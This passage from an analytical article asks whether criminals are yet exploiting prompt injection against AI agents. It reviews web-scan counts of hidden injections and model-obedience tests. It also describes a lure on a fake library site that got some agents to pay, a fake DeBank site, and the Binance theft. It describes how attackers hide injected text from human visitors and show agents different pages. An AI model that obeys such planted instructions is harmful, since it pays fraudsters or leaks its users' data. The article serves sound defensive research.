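Khodayari and colleagues class the disruptive injections as offensive, but a site owner who tells a data scraper to return random numbers may just want it to leave. A narrower count would include only the 13 attempts at data theft and the 157 disruptive injections that contained commands such as deleting files or a database. Together these make up about 1% of the total, so counting every injection as an attack gives a number roughly 90 times larger.

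About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as comments in the code and the headers that a server sends before the page. Site owners had hidden other injections in different ways, for example by matching the text's colour to the background, which brought the total that human visitors could not see to 87%. This is weak evidence of bad intent, because a site owner has no reason to show people a message meant for machines. The danger is also limited because more than half of the injections were in headers, which an assistant that receives only the page's text would not receive.

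Many of the injections were also old. Of the Common Crawl pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. These figures can't show how fast the practice is growing, because the researchers started with pages that had an injection in October 2025 and so missed pages whose injections had been removed before then.

### Do models obey these injections?

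Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the formatting that would show a model that a passage was hidden from readers. Commercial models with private weights followed the injection in only 0.6% of trials across all formats.

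Some of these low rates have little to do with resistance. When the models received everything the server sent, 26% of the trials ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model warned about the injected instructions but still obeyed them, for example by switching to German.

The 8% does not measure how often a criminal could hijack an agent, because the models only had to write a summary and had no opportunity to send a file or make a payment. Most of the injections were also simple copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. The experiment is good evidence that the injections now on the web rarely work, but much weaker evidence about the carefully revised attacks that have beaten current models in laboratory tests.

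### What does a web scan miss?

A criminal who wants a particular company's files has little reason to put the attack on a public page. An email like the one in EchoLeak reaches the right person's assistant, and a web scan won't find it.

The same is true of private documents, calendar invitations and chat messages. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how an attacker can plant instructions in the data or tools that an AI assistant uses in Google's office software, sometimes without the user typing anything. Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, so it contains little social media content. Google knows of injections on social media and plans to study them separately.

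Even on the public web, an attacker can avoid a scan by showing one page to ordinary visitors and crawlers and another to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their search would miss this, as well as injections in other languages or unfamiliar wording. A search for familiar phrases finds crude attacks more easily than subtle ones. It could miss the forged approvals that fooled models in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, which contain no order to ignore anything, or a planted false fact, which gives no instructions. Google's finding that real attacks are unsophisticated therefore partly reflects how it searched for them.

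A scan can't find victims either. Victims come to light only if someone notices the attack, traces it to the text that caused it and tells the public. Many companies would be unable to trace an attack because their logs aren't good enough, and those that do find the cause may prefer to keep it private.

### Lures that ask an agent for money

By mid-2026, security companies had found injections with a clearer criminal purpose. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42 had documented 22 techniques in active use by March. One case, which Unit 42 believed was the first of its kind, used hidden instructions to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

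Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two more campaigns. In one, the attacker built a website that looked like the documentation for a Python library and filled it with search terms, so that a developer's AI agent would find it when looking for the library. The attacker used hidden text to tell the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and an agent that paid in cryptocurrency would receive a fake access key. Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories, each pointing to a similar site.

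Zscaler tested the lure on an agent that had a web browser, a payment tool and no spending limit. It ran the agent with 26 models, and four paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two of Meta's Llama 3 models. All four have successors. The other campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that told AI systems to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models treated the fake site as official when they also had the real site's address. Without that address, GPT-5.4 did so in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

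Zscaler obtained these results in a sandbox, without real money, but says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none matched the small sum the site requested. This does not rule out victims, because card payments would not appear in the wallet. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment would not prove that an agent made it.

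Zscaler's director of security research, Amit Banker, told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. If so, victims might never notice their losses, which is a good reason to look harder for them but doesn't show that any occurred. Zscaler's report documents no losses, yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Anyone who treats such entries as confirmed harm would therefore count this one.

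### Was the Binance theft a prompt injection?

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used one of Binance's own AI tools in the attack. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack that began in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that contained malware. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who the engineer worked with. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and, after several interviews, sent a coding test that installed more malware. On 20 October, they used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen login details to run a malicious script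 against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets.

*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes Binance's list of the hackers' methods, which includes "compromised internal AI tooling". That could mean that the hackers gave the AI tool ordinary commands from the engineer's account. It could also mean that they replaced the tool with a malicious version, since Greig reports that they had gained the ability to replace legitimate tools, or that they planted text that the tool read and obeyed, which would be prompt injection. Neither Constantin nor Greig mentions prompt injection when describing Binance's findings, so there is no good reason to count the theft as an example of it.

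In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, said the rest of the attack relied on conventional methods such as malware, a fake recruiter and reused login details, along with a permission that was too broad. Segal said that "None of it required a model", and thought the attack was new because the victim had an AI tool for the hackers to use.

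At companies that use AI agents, an intruder who takes over an employee's computer may also gain whatever access that employee's AI assistant has, without having to trick the model. A filter that looks for injected text would not help, because the commands would seem to come from a legitimate user. Limiting the assistant's permissions would help against both this attack and prompt injection.

The theft also shows the danger of an unrehearsed response. Greig reports that Binance lost valuable time working out how to revoke access during the attack. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the hackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft. Few companies have a tested procedure for shutting down their AI systems, so few would be confident of doing better.

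### Why attackers may already lead

An attacker needs only one working route for getting outside text to an agent, so a defender has to protect all of them. Researchers have published many such routes, and anyone can download tools that automate the attempts, so a criminal would not have to invent anything. Companies leave unfixed most of the dangerous flaws in their AI products that testers report to them.

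The rewards are also growing. Google argues that prompt injection used to bring criminals too little for the effort and expense, because a hijacked system often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents can now send messages, run code and make payments, and attackers can use AI to reduce their own effort and expense. Google therefore expects more and better attacks.

Many injections also stay on the web for a year or more, so a criminal could publish one today that later tricks an agent a company has not yet built. The $3 payment scam looks like an early attempt to make money this way, and small losses spread across many victims could continue for a long time before anyone recognised the pattern.

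These are good arguments that criminals could do serious damage, and the absence of reported victims does little to weaken them because so few companies keep adequate logs. But they mostly concern ability and opportunity, and do not show that criminals are carrying out such attacks on a large scale.

### Why the lead may be mostly potential

If criminals were using prompt injection effectively, we would expect at least a few large losses with a clear explanation. The web scans, the payment lures and the Binance theft provide no such case. By February 2026, Google had found little sign that attackers had adopted the methods researchers published the year before. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts at data theft in a collection that included 1.2 billion web addresses.

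Money may explain this better than any defence. If 10,000 agents with payment tools visited the fake software library and 15% paid, about the share of models that paid in Zscaler's test, the attacker would make $4,500. A fake job interview helped the Binance hackers steal more than a million times as much. As long as malware and stolen passwords work this well, a skilled criminal has little reason to switch to an attack that may fail when the victim changes models.

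An attack may fail even if the agent obeys the attacker. A bank can block the payment, the software can ask the user for approval, or the agent may have no access to anything valuable. Laboratory tests often leave out these obstacles, as Zscaler did when it removed the spending limit.

The main weakness of this argument is its evidence. Public web pages are a poor place to look for targeted attacks, and the latest snapshot in Google's comparison was ten months old by December 2026. Still, for prompt injection by criminals, "mostly potential" fits the public evidence better than "attackers lead". That could change quickly, because a lack of incentive seems to be holding criminals back, and companies increase the incentive each time they give an agent access to money or confidential files.

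### Which data would settle it?

Email services and companies that run agents can best measure real attacks. They could publish how many injections their systems received, how many an agent obeyed and how many caused harm. The number received would mean little by itself, since a million blocked emails could reflect either a serious threat or a harmless one. The table lists these counts and three other kinds of data that would help.

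| Data | Result that would favour "attackers lead" | Result that would favour "mostly potential" |
|---|---|---|
| Injections received, obeyed and harmful, from email and agent providers | Agents regularly carry out harmful actions for outsiders | Many attempts but very few harmful actions |
| Causes of confirmed thefts and leaks | Prompt injection is a regular cause | Stolen logins and ordinary software faults explain nearly all of them |
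| Time from the publication of an attack to its first criminal use | Criminals usually act before companies have fixed the flaw | Companies usually fix it first, or criminals never use it |
| Repeated web scans with the same method and published counts | Working attempts at theft multiply | Pranks and site owners' messages still dominate |

Investigators could estimate from a random sample how many thefts and leaks involving AI agents also involve prompt injection. If they examined 300 incidents and found no prompt injection in any of them, the true share would probably be below 1%. But they would need logs that show which text led to each action, and they would miss incidents that nobody had noticed.

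Researchers could use decoys to find some of the attacks that the web scans miss, such as those sent by email or shown only to AI agents. They could set up mailboxes and browsing agents that appear to belong to real companies, give them invented files and fake payment details, and record who tries to steal this data. A decoy would attract fewer targeted attacks than a real bank, so the results would probably be an underestimate.

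Binance may be able to clear up its own case sooner. It has hired a security company to check its findings, according to Greig. If Binance kept the AI tool's logs from 20 October, the reviewers should be able to tell whether the hackers logged in and gave the tool commands, replaced it, or planted text for it to read.
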